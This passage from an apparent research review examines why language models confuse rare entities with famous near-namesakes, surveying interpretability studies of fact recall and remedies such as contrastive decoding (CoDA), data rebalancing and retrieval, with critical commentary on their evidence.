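The linear memory described earlier shows why this need not be crosstalk. Crosstalk makes a rival's score too high, whereas a question that matches the stored key poorly, such as a reverse question, makes the right answer's score so low that even a weak default answer can outscore it. In both cases the fact is still in the weights, and asking for it in a more favourable way can make the error disappear. Calderon and colleagues graded answers without tracing the wrong ones to other entities, so their results don't show how often a rival was involved.

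Thinking helps with either problem. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. In Scientist QA, a model that thinks can generate the probe question, whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize, and then use the answer. That would explain Claude's improvement whether the original obstacle was a rival fact or a poor match.

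Models can also have the facts and fail to apply them. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that models often disregard their own numerical knowledge when they rank two entities. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions in the style of the car-wash example and put the decisive condition in each prompt. Gemini got 3.6 percent of them wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8 percent, Claude 16.2 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 Chat 36.4 percent. These questions don't depend on any fact about a rare entity, so interference between two such facts can't have caused these errors.

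An error when the model answers both probes correctly is therefore good evidence that it failed to use what it knows, but doesn't show why. If crosstalk is the cause, errors should also increase with the similarity of the two scientists. Scientist QA can't test this because Hu and colleagues kept only the most similar pairs. A test could also match each scientist with a dissimilar one of equal fame and ask about the same decisive fact.

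## What do measurements inside the network show?

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the vectors it computes at each word and layer, copy a vector from one question into another, or switch off part of the network and see how the answer changes. These methods have produced a rough account of how a transformer recalls a fact and where it could mix up two entities.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

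A transformer keeps a vector for each token of the prompt, and every layer adds to it. In the prompt "Elena Marovec was born in", the surname will probably be several tokens long, and no single token identifies her. In the early layers, attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) combine information from the name's tokens in the vector at the last token of the name. Feed-forward layers in the early and middle part of the network then add information associated with her to that vector. In later layers, other attention heads copy an attribute to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

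*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) tested whether the enrichment matters. When the researchers replaced the enriched vectors for a name in GPT-2 with earlier versions, the later layers extracted the attribute up to 50 percent less often. The enriched vector also contains far more than the answer. When a later attention layer ranked the right attribute first, the name's own vector had ranked it only about 1,000th on average, so extraction must be quite selective.

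In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found much the same arrangement in Google's Gemma 2 models. They ran a model on a familiar name, copied vectors from that run into a run with an unfamiliar name, and measured how much this restored the right answer's lead.

Several attention heads contribute to the extraction, and their outputs add up. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), some heads attend mainly to the name and promote its attributes whatever the question is, such as "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads attend mainly to the relation and promote the right answer about as much as many other answers of the same type. For a birthplace question, these heads would promote Oslo, Lisbon and many other cities together, so the model would need information from the name to pick the right one. If the name contributes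 little, the model will presumably choose a common city.

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) reports a result that doesn't fit this outline. It studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned about an entity. The researchers disabled five consecutive feed-forward layers at a time, at the tokens that represent the entity. The models then followed the prompt more when the entity appeared in a picture, but little changed when the entity was a written name. For written names, either other parts of the network can do the same work or disabling five layers is not enough to disrupt it.

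### Where two entities could get mixed up

A model could confuse Marovec with the famous Marovic while it reads the name. If the two names produce nearly the same vector, the model can still answer Lisbon even when every later step works correctly. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) measured how well the vectors for mentions of one entity cluster apart from those for other entities in five models. The scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.9 on measures similar to precision and recall, so the separation is good but incomplete. Early layers already contained much of the information about identity.

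In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that identify an entity. For each of 200 popular entities, they searched for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to prompts about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 percent of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Multiplying the activity of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 cut the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The researchers found such a selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities.

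They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving X the average vector of many entities, and switching on one entity's neuron. For questions the model could answer with the real name, a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when they switched on another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker in the other models they tested.

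Most misspellings of Obama's name activated the same neuron. This is useful when a user makes a typing error, but such a neuron might also respond to a different person with a similar name, which Yona and colleagues did not test. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, however, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated a signal for *unknown* entities in Gemma 2 2B. Whether a model recognizes a misspelled name may therefore depend on the model and the misspelling.

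The two could also mix during the lookup. The vectors for Marovec and Marovic might be distinct but similar enough that the feed-forward layers return some of Marovic's attributes along with Marovec's. This is the same kind of crosstalk as in the linear memory described earlier. Finally, the lookup might return Oslo correctly, but the later heads might give the name too little attention to bring Oslo to the end of the prompt. Any of these failures could make the model print "Lisbon", so telling them apart requires measurements at each stage.

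### Inattention to the distinguishing detail

Huang, Yan and colleagues, who tracked how overshadowing rises and falls during training, also examined which connections in the network distinguish the rare prompt from the frequent one. They treated the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, with edges from each node to the later nodes that receive its output.

To score an edge, they ran the model on the rare prompt and on the frequent prompt and recorded how much the output of the sending node changed. They then estimated how strongly the receiving node's input affects M, the rare answer's lead over the frequent answer:

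edge score ≈ average of (change in the sender's output × effect on M per unit of input to the receiver)

For example, if the sender's output changes by 2 and each unit of change raises M by 0.3, the score is 0.6. The researchers discarded edges with scores close to zero and called the remaining network a circuit.

They then measured how much attention the heads in the circuit gave to the distinguishing token. The random-token prompts had five tokens, four of them shared, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give the distinguishing token 0.2. As the relative hallucination rate R fell during training, the average attention to this token rose, and heads that gave it more than 0.2 joined the circuit. While R was rising, some of those heads left the circuit.

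In one circuit of 400 edges, the rare answer's score overtook the frequent answer's in layer 5, as the frequent answer's score began to rise more slowly. An attention head in that layer attended heavily to the distinguishing token and passed its output to the next feed-forward layer. The preceding feed-forward layer seemed partly responsible for the head's focus on that token. These measurements come from one network at one point in training, and a larger model may divide the computation differently among its components.

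The correlation between attention and overshadowing does not show which causes the other. The scoring also favours this result because it selects connections that respond to the difference between the two prompts. As a model learns to tell the prompts apart, heads that attend to the distinguishing token should enter the circuit largely because of how the scoring works. Changing the attention directly is a better test. Zucchet and colleagues came close to doing this when they gave a new network the attention patterns of a trained one, and the period of common answers disappeared.

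If inattention is the cause, the network fails to route the surname to the end of the prompt, which is a different failure from leakage between stored facts. Suppose the network stores the facts about Marovec and Marovic with perpendicular keys, so that neither can interfere with the other. If no later head attends to the surname, only the question "Where was someone born?" reaches the end of the prompt. The questions about the two people then have the same key, and the network gives the most common answer to both.

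### What pruning restored

Huang, Yan and colleagues also used the circuit to change answers. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M on invented facts, with five frequent statements for each rare one, and chose some rare prompts that the model still got wrong. For each prompt, they searched for the number of edges that gave the rare answer its greatest lead, then ran the model with only those edges. The paper prints four cases, with these probabilities for the first token of each answer:

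| Invented subject | Right answer, full model | Wrong answer, full model | Right answer, pruned | Wrong answer, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrono-Filter | 20% | 74% | 32% | 15% |
| Psionic wave emitter | 18% | 37% | 46% | 4% |
| Ectoplasmic Conduit | 2% | 49% | 47% | 28% |
| Shard Relic | 7% | 92% | 51% | 2% |

(For the Chrono-Filter, the paper's two columns of predictions seem to be swapped, because they match the reported leads only in the opposite order. The table uses that order.)

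The right answer ranked first in all four pruned networks. In the Ectoplasmic Conduit case, the full model had not ranked it in its top four. Pruning mostly removed heads that gave the distinguishing detail little attention, which is consistent with a routing failure. The results also suggest that the model had learned something about the rare facts before it could state them.

Two controls would make that inference firmer. The first is to run the same search for a third, false answer, because the search rewards any circuit that favours the chosen answer. If it succeeded as easily, the four cases would be weak evidence of what the model had stored. The second is to check whether the pruned network still answers the five frequent questions correctly, because a change that merely reversed the model's preference would fix one answer and break five. Huang, Yan and colleagues report neither control,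 and they acknowledge that the method still needs a comprehensive evaluation.

The researchers tried to find the answers without an answer key. Their program deletes words from the prompt one at a time and tracks how the likely answers change. It treats the answer that ranks highest on average across the shortened prompts as the frequent one, and the answer that gains most when the shared words are deleted as the rare one. This method could in principle work on real questions, but it assumes that the right answer is already among the model's top candidates.

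### New facts damage old ones with similar names

The circuit analysis concerns how a question reaches the stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues studied whether the facts interfere with each other. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B new facts and tested it on old ones, which they chose from facts it recalled correctly under 20 different prompts. In a preliminary experiment, they trained the model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 percent, then fell to 78 percent as the model learned the new ones. Without the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

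The main experiment used a single question, which country a place is in. The researchers invented two sets of places. One set had names built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the other had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place a real country at random and varied the number of places from a thousand to a million.

The model learned all the new facts in both conditions. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 percentage points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale. The model evidently had room for a million extra facts, so lack of capacity can't explain the larger drop. Nor can the habit of answering every question, because both conditions trained it equally.

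Kaplan and colleagues then replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers, which gave them four degrees of similarity. They measured similarity in the original model, before any new training, as the average cosine between the vectors of invented places and real cities in the last layer (1 means the same direction). The results with 10,000 new facts were:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
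|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name built from real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage rises with similarity, but not in proportion. From the first row to the last, similarity increases by a little over half, while the damage grows almost fivefold. The researchers claim only that their associative-memory theory predicts the order of the four conditions. The absolute similarities should be interpreted cautiously, because in the middle layers one version of the measure was close to its maximum for every type of name.

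This is the best evidence here that facts about similarly represented entities interfere with each other inside a language model. However, it concerns damage during training, and a model that no longer gives the right country for Milan may not be giving Bergadena's country instead. The damage would count as amalgamation only if the wrong answers were the countries of similar new places. Kaplan and colleagues report how many old answers became wrong, but not which countries the model gave instead.

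The other measurements don't show whether the wrong answers came from the new places. The researchers varied the new answers as well as the names, using real countries, invented countries or random labels. Places with realistic names caused a fall of 38 to 41 points whichever type of answer they were given. The number of errors therefore depends on the names, but the wrong answers could still have come from the new places in every condition. Counting how often the model placed a real city in an invented country would have been particularly informative, because the model could only have learned of that country from the new data.

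The new facts could also do damage without passing on their answers. In a middle layer, the vectors for known places moved from their original directions by a cosine distance of about 0.11 when the model learned name-like places, and about 0.05 when it learned random identifiers. On average, the vectors of old and new places moved apart. If Milan's vector has changed, it may match its stored fact less well, so that Italy gets a low score and the model answers with some default country. The theory leaves this out because it holds the keys fixed and changes only what the memory returns.

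A small change to the experiment would distinguish leakage from a poor match. The researchers could put all the new places with names like "Milan" in Greece and an equal number with names like "Lyon" in Peru. If errors about Milan then favoured Greece and errors about Lyon favoured Peru, the old places would be taking the new places' attributes. Random country assignments obscure this effect because the new places with names like a real one's shift errors about it towards many different countries.

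Accuracy fell more on facts that the model recalled less reliably. In the preliminary setting, accuracy on facts that it answered correctly under only some prompts fell from 64 to 43 percent, a loss of 21 points compared with 13 for facts it recalled reliably. Rare facts are more likely to be recalled unreliably, so later training may harm them more. The damage also seems to involve the feed-forward layers. When the researchers trained only those layers, the model learned the new facts and forgot the old ones about as much as usual. Training only the attention layers caused little forgetting, but the model also learned almost none of the new facts.

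### Features that signal a known entity

A model may also have an internal signal that it recognises a name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a few active features from a very large set. They asked Gemma 2 about films, songs, cities and basketball players, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

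Across all four entity types, some features responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones. Strengthening an unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening a known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals and could make the model invent facts about a player who does not exist.

Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also reduced the attention that the later, attribute-extracting heads gave to the name, even when the name was famous, while strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. This suggests that rarity itself could cause a routing failure. A name that the model treats as unfamiliar gets less attention and so has less influence on the answer, and the model can then produce a common attribute without any interference from a particular famous person. The interventions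 were very large, though, at about twice the length of the vectors they modified, and the effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default and features for known entities suppress them. When asked which sport the fictional Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the known-entity features, it named a seemingly random sport instead, sometimes chess.

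The same mechanism helps explain a naturally occurring error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were active, although more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to activate known-entity features, even though the model seemingly had no paper of his to name.

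If this pattern is general, false answers should be most common for moderately well-known people, whom the model recognises but knows little about. The most obscure people would get a refusal, at least from models trained to give one. But recognition only affects whether the model answers, not whose attribute it gives. Anthropic regards the ImageNet paper as a plausible guess for someone known to work on deep learning. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, the model refused to answer rather than naming one of Karpathy's real papers, so the experiment gave no evidence that a famous paper had been blocking a correct one.

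*HalluSAE* (2026) reports features that are more specific to this error. Two of them were active mainly in answers where one entity had replaced another, while others accompanied wrong numbers. Such features could help detect an amalgamated answer. But a feature can also become active because the replacement has already happened earlier in the network, so its link to the error doesn't by itself show at which stage the entities were confused.

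### Weakening the popular competitor

The most informative test would be to weaken the popular fact or representation and see whether the rare answer returns, but no published study seems to have done this. In the linear memory, subtracting Marovic's fact makes Oslo the top answer. It is not known whether something similar happens in a language model.

A forum post, *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, describes the opposite intervention. Its author found 4,697 features that were active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for the same prompt about Michael Batkin, and added them to Batkin's prompt. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 8.7 percent, and doubling the strength of the features raised it to 12.5 percent, making "basketball" the top answer. At five times the strength, the model's predictions broke down.

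Anthropic's general recognition features had led to a random sport, whereas features taken from Jordan's prompt led to Jordan's sport. A famous person's representation can therefore carry an attribute over to another name if someone inserts it, but this doesn't mean that the network does so on its own. The 4,697 features were all those that differed between the prompts, so they probably include some for basketball itself, and adding those would favour "basketball" even if they had nothing to do with Jordan. Batkin is also fictional, so there was no right answer to restore.

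The author also tried removing features, but only from Jordan's prompt. Removing all 4,697 lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8 to 42.3 percent, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by almost as much, so the drop came from damaging the network in general. Any attempt to weaken a competitor needs a control like this random removal.

The single neurons that Yona and colleagues found would be a more precise tool. Their work showed that suppressing a model's knowledge of one famous person can leave its knowledge of another almost intact. The missing step is to find rare entities that receive a famous neighbour's attribute, confirm with probe questions that the model can state the correct one, and then silence the neighbour's neuron. The control would be to silence the neuron of someone equally famous but unrelated.

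The method of silencing the neuron matters because multiplying its activity by −3, as in the Obama example, reverses its effect instead of removing it. In a test that offered only Lisbon and Oslo, suppressing Lisbon would make the model choose Oslo even if it had stored nothing about Marovec. Setting the neuron to its usual level for unrelated prompts and asking an open question would avoid this, because the model could choose any city. If the model then answered Madrid or London, the likelier explanation would be a general preference for common birthplaces.

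If Oslo did return, the next step would be to find where the confusion occurred. These neurons are in the first few layers, where the model is still identifying whom the name refers to. If Marovic's neuron is active when the prompt contains "Marovec", the model has partly misidentified the name, and the two people's facts may still be stored separately. To test for leakage during the lookup, researchers would have to weaken only Marovic's stored birthplace, without changing how the model identifies the name. They could use one of the editing methods that change a single fact in a model's weights.

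## What reduces these errors, and what does that reveal about their cause?

Suppressing a neuron associated with a related, better-known entity would target one suspected cause. Most remedies that researchers have tested are less targeted and change how the model chooses its words, what it trains on or what text it receives. The success of such a remedy is evidence about the cause only if some other explanation implied that it would fail.

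### Subtracting the answer without the detail

If a detail in the question has too little effect on the answer, contrastive decoding is one way to try to enlarge that effect. In its ordinary form, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, a program runs a strong and a weak model on the same text and subtracts the weak model's log-probabilities from the strong model's. High probabilities that both models assign to the same word cancel out.

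Zhang and colleagues adapted this in 2024 as self-contrastive decoding, and in 2025 they revised it as CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge). CoDA needs only one model, because the same model without the detail takes the place of the weak one. It works as follows:

1. Mask one token of the question and compare the model's probabilities for the next token with and without it.
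2. Repeat this for the other tokens, using a detection score to find a detail that has too little effect.
3. Discard every candidate answer whose probability, given the full question, is less than 1 percent of the top candidate's.
4. Score the remaining candidates by subtraction and output the one with the highest score:

score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question without the detail)

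CoDA ranks possible answers by how much the name in the question raises their probabilities, rather than by the probabilities themselves. Suppose a model that is asked where Elena Marovec was born gives Lisbon a probability of 0.40 and Oslo 0.05. With her name masked, it gives them 0.50 and 0.01. Lisbon's score is ln(0.40/0.50), or −0.22, and Oslo's is ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61, so the answer changes from Lisbon to Oslo.

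Without the cut-off in the third step, a nonsense word whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would easily beat Oslo. But the cut-off also limits what CoDA can recover. When Lisbon has a probability of 0.40, the cut-off is 0.004, so the program would discard Oslo if its probability were 0.003. Badhe and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary sampling methods, which often drop the least likely tokens and may lose a rare correct answer as a result.

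Some candidates pass the cut-off only when the question is complete. If Oslo's probability without the name were 0.004, it would fall below the masked question's cut-off of 0.005. For these "escaping" tokens, CoDA replaces the masked-question probability with the lowest such probability among the candidates that the detail made less likely. If that is 0.006, Oslo scores ln(0.05/0.006), or 2.12. The replacement stops tiny probabilities from producing enormous scores.

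The method can also promote a wrong answer if it is distinctive. Marovec's surname looks Slavic, so her name might raise Zagreb's probability from 0.006 to 0.04. Zagreb then scores 1.90 and beats Oslo, although the model gave Oslo a higher probability. The cut-off doesn't exclude Zagreb, because Zagreb's probability is ten times the cut-off.

CoDA can also introduce errors on questions that the model already answers correctly. If the famous Elena Marovic's name raises the probability of the correct answer, Lisbon, from 0.50 to 0.95 and that of Funchal from 0.006 to 0.02, CoDA will answer Funchal. So it matters that the program applies the subtraction only when a detail is overshadowed.

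### An inconsistent detection score

The detection score is supposed to determine that decision, but its description contradicts itself. The 2025 score combines the sum of the negative subtraction scores, which come from candidates that the detail made less likely, with a reward for each escaping token. A detail that introduces new candidate answers usually gets a high score, while a detail with no effect gets zero because the two sets of probabilities are identical.

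Zhang and colleagues explain in the preprint that the reward shows whether escaping tokens outweigh overshadowing, so a positive score should mean that the detail is influencing the answer. Yet they state in both the preprint and the published version that a positive score marks an overshadowed detail. The first Marovec example scores −0.22, which by the printed rule means no overshadowing, even though the model answers Lisbon.

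If the program follows the printed rule, it amplifies details that already have a clear effect. That could still improve answers, since subtraction can't amplify a detail that has no effect. But it wouldn't detect overshadowing as the researchers define it.

The 2024 score has a different problem. For each candidate it uses

−log(0.5 + 0.5 × p(y | without detail)/p(y | with detail)),

and replaces negative results with zero. The researchers intend candidates that the detail made more likely to get zero. As printed, the formula does the opposite, giving 0.51 to Oslo and zero to Lisbon.

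The detection results are also weaker than they look. Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors caught. On the Celebrity dataset, the detector's F1 was 64 to 74 percent for three models that hallucinated on 81 to 86 percent of the prompts. If the detection test used the same prompts, a program that always predicted an error would have scored 89 to 93 percent. But the detector beat this baseline for Phi-2 on random tokens, where errors were less common.

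### Results on models from 2023

In the 2024 paper, self-contrastive decoding reduced hallucination by 11.2 to 39.4 percent in relative terms. The largest reduction was for Phi-2 on event dates, where the rate fell from 23.1 to 14.0 percent. For Llama-2-7B on random tokens at 100:1, the rate fell from 96.1 to 82.6 percent, so most of the errors remained. If this rate counts only the frequent wrong answer, as R does, changing an answer from Lisbon to Zagreb would count as an improvement even if both were wrong.

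The tests of CoDA avoid that weakness by measuring exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the right one. Zhang and colleagues compared it with several other methods on Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B:

| Method | Llama, random tokens | Llama, event dates | Mistral, random tokens | Mistral, event dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 20.8% | 41.4% | 21.6% | 39.5% |
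| Chain of thought | – | 40.4% | – | 37.0% |
| Self-reflection | 23.8% | 42.5% | 24.9% | 42.4% |
| Self-consistency | 16.4% | 40.2% | 20.8% | 37.9% |
| DoLa | 31.8% | 53.6% | 34.6% | 51.0% |
| CoDA | 46.8% | 65.0% | 49.5% | 61.2% |

Chain of thought has the model reason in writing before it answers. In self-reflection, the model reviews several of its own answers and writes a new one. In this form of self-consistency, it picks the answer that agrees best with the others. Self-consistency gave slightly worse results in all four tests, which would make sense if the answer the model repeats is usually the wrong one.

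The low starting scores suggest that the test questions were the rare ones. At every imbalance ratio, at least two thirds of the statements are frequent, so a model that had learned those would score much higher than 21 percent on a mix of both. A test of only rare questions favours any method that penalises the frequent answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many frequent questions CoDA answers wrongly, which is the kind of error the Funchal example illustrates.

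The reported gains extend to two public datasets, neither of which tests rare entities. MemoTrap includes requests for proverbs with unusual endings, and Llama's exact match on these rose from 28.8 to 41.9 percent. NQ-Swap gives the model a passage in which a random name has replaced the true answer and counts the replacement as correct, so the model has to suppress the true answer. Llama's score there rose from 8.5 to 26.8 percent.

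The 2024 experiments tested a simpler remedy, repeating the rare condition in the prompt. This lowered the hallucination rate in nine comparisons and raised it in ten. If a short detail is overshadowed only because it makes up too little of the prompt, repeating it should have helped more consistently. However, the repetition also gave the prompt a form that the models had not seen in training.

### What a recovered answer says about the cause

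Llama answered 79.2 percent of the random-token questions wrongly without CoDA, and CoDA raised its score by 26 points. CoDA must therefore have corrected at least 32 percent of Llama's errors, and the same calculation gives at least 35 percent for Mistral. Few of these corrections can be luck, because the right answers were random tokens from a large vocabulary. In these cases the model had learned something about the rare fact, and the detail still influenced its probabilities. Huang, Yan and colleagues found similar evidence by pruning circuits.

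This rules out complete ignorance as the cause of the corrected errors, but not a strong popularity prior. In the earlier Bayes example, the prior favoured Lisbon over Oslo by twenty to one, and the name favoured Oslo by four to one. If the masked question gives the model's prior, subtraction removes Lisbon's advantage and leaves the four-to-one evidence for Oslo, so Oslo wins. Subtraction would also correct an error caused by over-generalisation. A rule that events happen in Dubai raises the probability of Dubai with or without the distinguishing detail, so subtraction removes its effect.

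Whether subtraction also corrects crosstalk depends on what the program masks. Imagine two models, each of which gives Lisbon a score of 3 and Oslo a score of 2 before softmax. In both, the final "ec" of "Marovec" supplies Oslo's 2 points. In the first model, Lisbon's 3 points come from the words "born in", which amounts to a popularity prior. In the second, they come from "Elena Marov", the part of the name that she has in common with the famous Marovic. After subtraction, the scores are:

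| Masked text | Popularity prior | Crosstalk from Marovic |
|---|---|---|
| "ec" | Lisbon 0, Oslo 2 | Lisbon 0, Oslo 2 |
| The whole name | Lisbon 0, Oslo 2 | Lisbon 3, Oslo 2 |

CoDA's main version masks one token at a time, so it would correct both models and couldn't be used to distinguish them. Masking the whole name removes the leak from the comparison run, so subtraction can no longer cancel it. A real network won't combine evidence this neatly, but it would be easy to compare the two kinds of masking on little-known people with famous near-namesakes.

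Zhang and colleagues similarly used four named-entity tools to choose what to mask. Llama's exact match was 63.7 to 67.4 percent with these tools, compared with 65.0 percent when they masked each token in turn. These figures are for event dates, where the competing events don't have similar names, so they provide little evidence about leakage between near-namesakes.

DoLa contrasts the predictions of different layers in the same model, without masking anything, yet it achieved 42 to 53 percent of CoDA's gain. Part of CoDA's gain may therefore come from discounting the model's default answer in general, rather than from identifying the overlooked detail.

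### Later tests

No later study seems to have tested CoDA on current models. One obstacle is that CoDA needs the probabilities of many candidate tokens, which most commercial services don't provide. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) reports that a newer contrastive decoder beat ordinary decoding by an average of 6.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but the paper tests whether models follow a supplied text.

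*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* proposes a remedy called PopDebias. It treats the probability a model gives each multiple-choice option as a popularity prior multiplied by the probability the model would otherwise give, and divides out the prior. It estimates the prior's strength from the options' popularity and the model's confidence, after calibration on a small set of questions. Accuracy improved for all 22 open models, by up to 54.1 percentage points when the wrong options were especially popular.

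This result is weaker evidence for a popularity prior than it appears, because the test is biased towards the method. In the version where all the wrong options are more popular than the right one, always picking the least popular option would score 100 percent without any factual knowledge. Discounting popularity therefore helps in that version whatever caused the errors.

All these methods can work only if the model has stored the relevant fact. Kim and colleagues found that methods applied while the model is answering, including one that contrasts layers, corrected almost no confabulations, which they attribute to missing knowledge. How often decoding could help with rare entities therefore depends on how much the model has stored about them. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, but the gap was much larger in small models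 such as Gemma3-4B. Subtraction may therefore be able to recover the most facts in large commercial models, but outsiders are least able to try it on those models.

### Changing the training data

Developers could also repeat rare facts in the training data or remove some copies of frequent ones, which should help under any of the three explanations. With more copies of Marovec's biography, the model should be less likely to guess her birthplace, or to replace it with Marovic's or with the answer a general rule would give. A lower error rate would therefore be useful, but it would not identify the cause.

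Repetition probably improves recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a strong correlation between a fact's frequency and whether a model recalls it, which appears early in training and grows stronger. The form of the repetition also matters. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught Qwen3-4B new facts by repeating a single statement of each. The model could recite the facts but often failed to use them in other kinds of questions. Training for eight times as many steps didn't fix this, but using 24 different prompts about a fact worked better than repeating one statement.

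Too much repeated data can also lower a model's general performance, and removing duplicates often improves it, according to earlier findings cited in *FictionalQA* (2025).

Rebalancing the training data has worked on a large scale, though for languages rather than facts. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes models that learn from images and text. Seven rare languages together made up 0.8 percent of the data, and the researchers raised each to 1 percent, a thousandfold increase for Maori. Performance improved on the rare languages and fell slightly on the common ones.

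Imbalance among facts is harder to correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual corrections would require a list of every condition that might overshadow another, which is impractical for a training corpus. Chan and colleagues managed it only for a small set, the names of countries. The Muon optimizer improves the learning of rare facts without changing the data.

None of these studies measures how often a rare entity received a neighbour's attribute before and after the change. The experiment proposed earlier, replacing Marovic's biographies with Tobias Quent's, would be better evidence of the cause, because a drop in errors would have to come from removing the similar name.

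### Supplying the facts

The most effective remedy is to give the model text that contains the answer. In Scientist QA, providing profiles of both scientists removed nearly all the errors. Results are much weaker when a system has to find the knowledge itself. Kim and colleagues report that methods using external knowledge corrected only about 20 percent of confabulations, and suggest that success depends on whether these methods supply the missing fact. *RPDR* (2026), which addresses questions about rare entities, recommends retrieval partly because models mix up rare facts with popular ones. But a correct answer after reading a document doesn't show whether the model had already stored the fact.

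Longer thinking is more informative about the cause because it adds no outside text. It removed most of Claude's and DeepSeek's errors in Scientist QA, so in those cases the models had probably stored the information they needed. Chain of thought brought no comparable improvement for Llama and Mistral on event dates. Those models are older and smaller, and the date of an invented event is a single arbitrary fact that a model can't work out from related knowledge.
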